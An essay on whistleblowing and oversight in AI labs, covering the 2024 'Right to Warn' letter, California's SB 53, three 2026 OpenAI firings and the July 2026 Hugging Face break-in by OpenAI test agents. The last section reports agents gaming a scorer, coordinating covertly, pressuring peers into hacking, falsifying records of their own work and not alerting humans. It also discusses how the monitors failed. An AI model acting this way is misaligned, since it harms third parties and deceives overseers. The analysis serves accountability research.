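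A government could change the scores by punishing any company that races. With a penalty of two points, racing would be worth 2 or −1, and slowing down would be better in both cases. But if the government caught only half of the offenders, the average penalty would be one point, which would exactly cancel the advantage of racing. The signers asked for technical tools as well as rules because a slowdown needs a reliable way to find out whether a company, or another country, is secretly training a more powerful model.

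Some signers may not see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If winning the race would be a disaster for the winner too, the 4 in the table might really be a 2. A company that expected its rival to slow down would then want to do the same, and would mainly need to be confident that the rival felt the same way. In that case the petition is useful even without a government programme, because it shows each company that people inside the others are worried. Schulman gave a similar reason for signing, saying the statement "helps establish common knowledge".

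Staff can do useful things before governments act, because many precautions wouldn't make a company fall behind its competitors. For example, OpenAI's employees could ask the company to test its models for flattery or to name someone to be on call at night, without an agreement with Google.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that by November 2026, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers reported that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives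 no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold a model back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is fair, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing.

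These employees had not really acted together. They spoke separately and anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell how many of their colleagues agree, and some of the people Mills interviewed worked elsewhere. They also made no joint demand of the companies. Going public as a group would have been difficult, because to convince outsiders they would have had to describe models that their employers keep secret and the public could not try. Google's protesters had an easier task in 2018, because most people can form an opinion about drones without technical evidence.

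Companies could learn more from these doubts by asking about them directly. Before a release, an independent office could ask everyone who has worked with the model whether they think it is safe enough, and publish the totals inside the company without names. People could object without much fear of retaliation. They couldn't see how others were voting, so early votes would not influence later ones, as early signatures may have at OpenAI in 2023. The secret vote would be only advisory unless the company agreed beforehand that, for example, objections from a third of the staff would delay the release.

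### When skills are no longer scarce

Employees' bargaining power may not last. Belfield expected universities to train more AI specialists, which would weaken each specialist's position unless demand grew as quickly. AI now looks like the bigger threat. In June 2026 Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, according to Axios. Engineers still supervise that work, and companies still compete hard for the best researchers. But if AI takes over most of the research too, a company could carry on after losing half its staff.

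Staff would then be losing their influence just as the danger the petition describes arrived. This is a reason to use that influence now, while companies still need them, to get rights that don't depend on being hard to replace. They could ask for a seat on the board's safety committee, a written power to delay a launch, or a rule that managers must tell staff about military contracts before signing them. Google's experience with its weapons pledge suggests they should also ask for a contract, or at least a rule that managers can't change alone.

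Many people who work on AI have never had much bargaining power. The freelancers who labelled text for OpenAI in 2019 were easy to replace, even though they were the first to see that the model had gone wrong. They would gain from joint action only if colleagues with more bargaining power included them in their demands, which doesn't always happen. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The protest helped end a rule forcing staff to settle such complaints in private arbitration, but Belfield records the change only for full-time workers.

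## Taking a concern outside the company: the 2024 letter, new laws and the 2026 firings

An employee who thinks managers have ignored a danger, and who can't find enough colleagues to press them, may consider telling a regulator, a journalist or an outside expert. Technology companies usually make staff promise to keep secrets, which discourages this. Until May 2024, OpenAI also made some departing employees choose between keeping money they had already earned and being free to criticise the company.

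### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, meaning that employees gradually earn the right to keep it. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, the company asked him to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise it. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Kokotajlo said the papers and the company's messages made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He refused, although the equity was worth nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

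Many employers offer departing staff extra money for their silence. Under OpenAI's exit papers, staff who refused to stay silent could lose pay they had already earned, which made refusing harder. The papers also silenced people who could have been especially useful to a regulator, since someone who resigns over safety knows what worried them and no longer has a manager to fear.

In May 2024 the news site Vox published documents and emails about the agreements. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and that it would not do so or enforce the clauses. Mowshowitz objected that saying it would not enforce the clauses did not release anyone from them. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to criticise a company that can afford a long lawsuit. Kokotajlo welcomed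 the change but was concerned that it had taken public pressure, and that leaders who had approved the policy claimed not to know about it.

### Four requests to AI companies

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Laws on whistleblowing didn't help much, because they focused on illegal conduct and many dangers of AI were not yet illegal. The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

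1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and don't punish such criticism by holding back vested pay.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise these concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
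4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, if one existed. Until one did, they wanted people to remain free to take concerns straight to the public.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and so did two who had left. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about. The named signers also included Daniel Ziegler, lead author of the 2019 paper about the OpenAI model that learned overnight to write sexually explicit text.

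The request about confidential information was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, replied that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that such disclosures could be dangerous. He also thought it would damage an informal bargain in which companies had let their staff voice worries about AI in public, even about human extinction, as long as they didn't share confidential information.

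Achiam's description was a little unfair, since the signers had agreed to try other routes first. But under their proposal, the person with the concern would often decide whether those routes had failed, and some people will decide wrongly. Unlike a training run stopped over a false alarm, which the company can restart, a published secret can't be taken back. Mowshowitz thought the request was "asking a lot" and suggested that in an extreme case a person might have to break the rules and accept the consequences.

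An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and others. Google declined to comment. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which offers staff an anonymous hotline and confirms that they may report to government agencies. The policy partly met the second request, but it didn't give staff similar freedom to consult an independent organisation. Two years later, that omission was central to a dispute over three dismissals.

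### The law in December 2026

California has the most detailed law on reporting dangers inside AI companies. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained AI models with extremely large amounts of computing power. The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive, and the US Congress has considered a national law but has not passed one.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
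|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | A proposal |
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees; a later version adds contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of the law and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
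| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Their employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public | The government or their employer |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research organisation, notes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify. New York's law protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

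The definition would not cover the medical chatbot that told a man with chest pain to wait until morning, even if it killed hundreds of people, because the deaths would happen one at a time and result from bad advice. It would also leave out the flattering version of GPT-4o and nearly all the unfair results that worried practitioners in the interview studies. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that atomic bomb tests in Nevada were also lawful and harmed people's health for decades.

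The law is also unclear about who can report a catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a small part of the safety team. It leaves out contractors, which would exclude freelancers such as the labellers who saw OpenAI's model go wrong in 2019. A contractor who works full time for one company might still persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators either.

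Other parts of SB 53 may prove more useful. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially misleading statements about those risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An older California law already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government or to a manager. If a company promises a certain test in its plan and managers skip it, a tester can report this without estimating how many people might die. However, companies now have a reason to write vaguer plans.

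The law gives large developers another duty that resembles the second request in the 2024 letter. According to the text published by FindLaw, they must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53. They must update the person reporting every month and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A board would therefore hear of a concern even if managers wanted to ignore it. An employee can use the channel in good faith but can claim retaliation only with reasonable cause to believe the report, so anonymity is the only protection for someone with just a vague suspicion.

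If a dispute reaches court, SB 53 helps the employee. She first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If the court thought there was a 65 per cent chance that it would have, the company would win under an ordinary more-likely-than-not test but probably lose under SB 53, because clear and convincing evidence requires much more certainty. The court can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees.

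OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, accusing him of leaking a planning document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. By his account, he had removed the confidential parts, and sharing such documents was normal. He also said OpenAI told him that his memo to the board about weak security was the reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. Under SB 53, that remark would be good evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him for the leak alone. He would still need to show that he had reasonable cause to believe that poor security created a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

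The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than 11 minutes. Damages from a lawsuit could be much higher, but the employee has to sue. LawAI also notes that the attorney general has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law. The office will at least need staff who can judge whether a danger is real, and it has announced it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

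The EU's directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including relatives whom an employer might punish. LawAI thinks SB 53's omission of relatives is a serious gap around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, so it comes closer than SB 53 to the 2024 letter's request about confidential information. A report must concern a breach of the AI Act, but many dangers would involve one because the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Transformer suggests that American staff might report to European officials if they can't find expert officials at home. It is doubtful that European law would then protect someone who works in California from a Californian employer.

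Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would let staff report a serious danger without identifying a law the company had broken or meeting SB 53's threshold of 50 people. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the federal proposals. They write that it's unclear whether current federal law would protect an employee who foresees that a model will break out of its testing environment and tells a government body.

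### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had invited to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

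A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues wrote that, until they were dismissed, staff could disagree openly about safety and the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. The three believed they had followed those norms, and each described different circumstances.

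Korbak's dismissal involved METR. The letter describes the investigation as "without precedent", with OpenAI writing its policies as it went along. The subject was sensitive, and he thought he had to communicate closely with METR for it to trust the company. In a separate post, he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. He added that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

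Balesni had been working on an agreement between AI companies not to make their models harder to monitor, which would have been hard to do without talking to people outside OpenAI. He said that he had discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the firings "pretextual".

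OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. She opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

The three also denied being the source for an article in *The Information* about designs that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours about a shared memo from the board, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever asked them about it.

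They made three main requests of OpenAI. The first was to keep its September 2026 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. The second was to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring them. The third was to publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules on how they may work with outside organisations.

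OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the researchers for raising concerns. It first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October the company said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company also called their conduct a "significant breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as adding that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

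An OpenAI spokesperson told journalists that the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. The company also released an internal memo in which a research leader praised their work, agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects people who speak up. METR declined to comment.

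| Disputed point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They spoke out about safety or worked with outside experts | They repeatedly mishandled sensitive information |
| Clarity of the rules | Policies for the METR investigation were still developing, and their conduct was normal at the time | The policies were clear |
| Information shared with outsiders | Balesni removed sensitive details first; Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood | Some was improper, but the company hasn't said what |
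| The executive's email | Wang opened one message by accident and reported it | No detailed public answer |

Several facts support the researchers' suspicion. All three had posted on X in September about safety concerns or the need to slow AI development. Two say OpenAI complained about their contact with outside safety groups, although such contact was part of their jobs. OpenAI has published very little that anyone could check.

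None of this is conclusive. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private, partly to avoid lawsuits, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of a bad motive. Nearly 400 of its employees had signed the petition to the government in July, and there is no sign that it dismissed anyone for signing. The researchers also can't easily know everything the company's investigators found.

The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. The general rules on confidential information could have been clear even if nobody had decided what Korbak could tell METR. Managers might have tolerated a lot of informal sharing for years, then enforced the rules strictly after the leak to *The Information*. In that case, the three would have broken a written policy while behaving as their colleagues did. The best test would be whether OpenAI has dismissed non-critics for similar conduct, but the public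 cannot find out.

An earlier case is similarly unclear. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that when almost nobody can prove retaliation, remaining employees become more afraid to speak up.

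### Would the law protect them?

If OpenAI's account is right, the researchers have little legal protection. Most employees in California work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. SB 53 forbids retaliation for protected reports but lets a company dismiss someone for unrelated misconduct.

Korbak's legal position is weak even if his own account is accurate. SB 53 probably covers him, since his job was to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. A cyberattack that a model carries out by itself is also one of the law's three kinds of catastrophic risk, though he would need reasonable cause to believe that it threatened harm on the required scale. But the law doesn't protect reports to METR, because METR is a private organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying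 that disclosures to outside safety organisations are "not protected by any law that I'm aware of". Bullock withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers.

Korbak could argue that talking to METR was his job and that he wasn't blowing the whistle. That argument makes OpenAI's decision look harsher, but it weakens his claim to protection under a law designed for whistleblowers.

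Balesni might have a better case because he says he discussed his work with board members and executives, who had authority over him. If he told them that a model posed a catastrophic danger, or that OpenAI was breaking SB 53, the law may protect what he said. A general discussion of how companies should keep their models easy to monitor would probably not be enough. He would also have to show that what he told them contributed to his dismissal, but he has publicly attributed it mainly to his contact with outsiders.

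Wang would have to show that the email was a pretext for punishing an earlier protected report. She doesn't describe one in her letter, and her posts on X can't count under SB 53 because the public isn't on the law's list of recipients either.

So even if the researchers are right about everything that happened, the law might not have protected most of what they did. Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". He may be right in the ordinary sense of the word, but the legal definition is much narrower.

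The law could have protected Korbak if he had believed that OpenAI was hiding a serious incident from the state and had taken the same information to California's attorney general, who subpoenaed the company in the same week that the dismissals became public. OpenAI would presumably have preferred him to talk to METR, which it had chosen. The law therefore gives a worried employee a reason to skip the outside expert and go directly to the authorities.

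Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. Anyone can start such an organisation, and some are close to rival companies or have weak security. Information about how to build a more dangerous model could do a lot of harm in the wrong hands, even if the person who shared it meant well.

But outside evaluators often understand AI better than a government office that has no AI experts yet. As a compromise, the state could approve a few evaluators, bind them to secrecy, and protect employees who take serious concerns to them. The signers of the 2024 letter asked for something similar, an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The compromise would work only if the law also protected the evaluators, since a company could otherwise punish them by ending their access.

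### Keeping secrets without silencing people

OpenAI has good reasons to keep secrets. A competitor could copy its methods, and a criminal could misuse a model with its safeguards removed. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the company guarded its secrets too loosely. Safety researchers also have reasons to want discretion, as the three did when *The Information* published an article that undermined their negotiations.

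Using vague rules to protect secrets has a serious drawback, because they most discourage the people who talk to outsiders as part of their jobs. Suppose a researcher has 50 conversations a year with outside evaluators and thinks each carries a 1 per cent chance of losing her job. By that estimate, her chance of losing it within a year is about 39 per cent. A sensible person would have fewer conversations, say less in each, or ask for a different job.

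A company could settle much of this before an outside investigation starts by listing in writing what staff may share and naming someone who can quickly approve anything else. A second person could check each sensitive document before it leaves the company, much as programmers review a change to code. If Balesni's managers had approved his documents in writing, the two sides would now have less to argue about. Evaluators could read the most valuable secrets on the company's own computers without taking copies.

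These steps would slow an investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had only six days inside OpenAI, according to Nolan, so each day spent waiting for approval would have used up a sixth of their time. The approver would have to answer within an hour or so, and staff would need permission to continue if no answer came.

Companies also need to distinguish between a reported mistake and a hidden one. If Wang's account is accurate, she told the executive about the email almost immediately and OpenAI used the incident to dismiss her. Other employees would then learn to close the message and say nothing. If she had looked through the inbox repeatedly, dismissal would be easier to defend. OpenAI could state that difference in its rules without discussing her case in public.

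The hardest decision is whether to dismiss someone who has recently raised a concern. Managers the person has criticised shouldn't decide alone, even if they are confident the misconduct is real. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could first examine the evidence, hear the employee's answer, and require the company to give its reasons in writing, all without revealing secrets to anyone outside. A committee of the company's own directors wouldn't persuade every critic, so in a serious dispute it could ask a retired judge to read the same documents and report whether they supported the dismissal.

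## When the teammates are AI agents: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Rules that protect staff who report a danger are useful only if a person notices the danger. AI agents, models that plan a task and carry it out with tools, now do much of the work that engineers used to do. At a company like Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code, an engineer who reviews a colleague's change is usually checking an agent's work.

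### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers who used software agents in their jobs, 12 of them daily. The developers oversaw their agents in at least four ways:

1. They set up controls before giving the agent a task.
2. They worked out a plan together with the agent.
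3. They watched the agent while it worked and stepped in if necessary.
4. They reviewed the result afterwards.

Only the last of these resembles ordinary code review, and the developers found it difficult with code they hadn't written. As a shortcut, some treated passing the tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

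This is sensible for a minor change, but agents sometimes learn to pass a test without doing the job. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. During training, it gained access to the original, copied it, and received a high reward. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would have approved the work.

The researchers drew 12 of the 17 developers from Microsoft, their own employer, partly because people elsewhere were worried about confidentiality agreements. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, so less experienced developers probably find the work harder. Interviews also can't show how many faults the developers missed.

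The amount of code to review is growing too. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study in which organisations using one company's coding agent accepted 26 per cent more changes than those that didn't. If reviewers had no extra time, each change would get about a fifth less attention. People may not notice that their checking has got worse. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

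Melo proposes measuring how long a developer takes to reach an informed judgement about an AI's suggestion. A very long time could mean the agent explained its work badly, and a very short time could mean the developer approved the suggestion without really looking at it. This is only a proposal, but a company could easily start recording these times and comparing them with later faults.

### What the agents did

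A developer with one agent can at least try to follow what it does. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

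The best account of what happened next is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data and code.

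The agents did not need the attack, even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and fail them for obtaining the text the wrong way. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's scorer did not check the record, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the text.

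### Whether any agent objected

The agents had their own form of peer oversight. They named owners for shared tools, asked one another to hold off while someone finished a job, and invited vetoes. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto appears to be the one that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others to use.

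Other chances to veto were a formality. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission, although neither had the authority to grant it.

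A few agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

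No agent told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Many of the practitioners in the interview studies would recognize the agents' reasons for not reporting. One thought that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no way to report, though they didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board, which was used by the agents involved in the break-in.

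This silence was unusual by Darley and Latané's formula for independent bystanders. If each of 1,200 agents had even a 0.25 per cent chance of reporting the others, there was a 95 per cent chance that at least one would do so. So either each agent's chance was tiny or the agents did not act independently. Both are likely, because about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and all of them could see what the others were doing.

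### Which people and monitors could have noticed

OpenAI had several chances to find the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board's significance |
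| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run with a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the package service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and shut the agents out | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
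| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI went public the next day |

The alert at OpenAI came about eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and it was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had found traces leading back to OpenAI, so the companies would probably have made the connection eventually.

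The response on 19 July was also slow, given how fast software can attack. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had read 956 of the passwords, keys and other secrets OpenAI kept in a cloud service.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they should do well on it and might do worse on an attack that looks different.

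An earlier alert might not have been enough either. On 27 June, on-call staff received an alert, found the message board and let the run continue. A faster way to stop the run, such as OpenAI's later Control Room, would not have changed that decision. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff thought stopping was unnecessary. They may have taken the agents' odd behavior for a normal part of a hacking test.

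Nobody connected the warnings, either. One team saw the message board in May and on-call responders saw it in June, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not realise the board mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, repaired the service, and allowed the same kind of test to start again two days later. The medical chatbot's defect got through in the same way, because the people with each half of the information never combined the two.

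OpenAI's accounts don't name the team that owned the ExploitGym tests or the one that saw the warning signs in May. The company has since promised rules on when staff must escalate signs of misconduct by a model, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The rule on restarting may be the most valuable, because under it a named person would have had to ask before 7 July whether the repairs dealt with the agents' behaviour as well as the damaged service.

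### Agents checking other agents

No company could employ enough people to read everything its agents write. Even in the investigation of this one incident, AI did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose the average was only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 100 hours to read a single transcript and about 65 working years to read them all, whereas the three investigators had six days.

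This is the best argument for having agents oversee agents, but it doesn't show how good the oversight would be. Melo warns that agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can make them seem more reliable than they are. For example, a model that can't recognise 5 per cent of faults and catches 95 per cent of the rest would miss almost 10 per cent of all faults. Ten reviewers that each missed that many independently would together miss fewer than one fault in ten billion. But ten copies of the model would still miss 5 per cent, because none of them can recognise those faults.

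Many of the Hugging Face agents recognised that the attack was wrong but went ahead to pass the test and help their peers. Giving each of them the power to stop the others might have formally produced k-oversight, but hardly any would have used it. OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to use improvised channels as well. Some of the cheating earned rewards, which made it more likely to happen again.

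The investigators had a milder form of the same problem. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, giving it a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst agent did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, made it sound too serious, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

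Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of an analyst agent lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one. They thought a human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

An overseer also needs an accurate record of what happened. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent falsified the record of its own actions at least once. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the records its graders and monitors use, though the two statements may be about different records. The examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But a more careful forgery could fool a monitor that reads only an agent's own account of its work.

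The evidence in favour of AI overseers comes mostly from OpenAI. After the incident, it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software from its public products, which tell models to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran records of the attack through its "auto-review" system, in which a second model judges risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

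These results suggest that a shared blind spot was not the main obstacle, since one AI model could recognise what was wrong with another's conduct when that was its job. The agents on the message board had instructions to complete a task, not to oversee one another, and nobody had given them an easy way to report one another. An agent with a clear duty to report and a direct way to contact a human would probably do better.

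However, OpenAI knew what the attack looked like when it ran these experiments. A fairer test would hide new kinds of misconduct among ordinary work and count how many the overseer reports. It could also include cases where other agents pressure the overseer to keep quiet, because agents repeatedly gave in to that kind of pressure in July.

An AI overseer would be more independent if it didn't share a task or a reward with the agents it checks and couldn't receive messages from them. A model from another developer would be less likely to have the same faults as the agents, though it may share some because companies train on similar data. People should also read a random sample of the work the overseer has passed, since reading only what it flags would never reveal what it misses.

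### Who answers for the attack

The agents can't pay damages, and OpenAI has already shut down the research model that did most of the harm, so only the people and the company are left to hold responsible.

Whoever advised on 27 June that the run could continue is the most obvious person to blame, but it would be unfair to treat that decision as the whole explanation. It can be traced to someone, as Thompson recommends, and stopping the run might have prevented everything that followed. Other people, however, gave agents impossible tasks, rewarded cheating in training, left the monitors off, and restarted the tests. Melo borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system who takes the blame when the wider system fails. An on-call engineer fits that description well if the company had never said when a run must stop.

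The same danger exists in everyday code review. If an engineer has only a few hours to approve thousands of lines from an agent, the approval establishes who will take the blame, but it isn't evidence that anyone understood the code. An employer that wants to hold reviewers responsible has to give them enough time to review the code and the power to refuse approval.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI's own reports contain evidence both for and against that claim.

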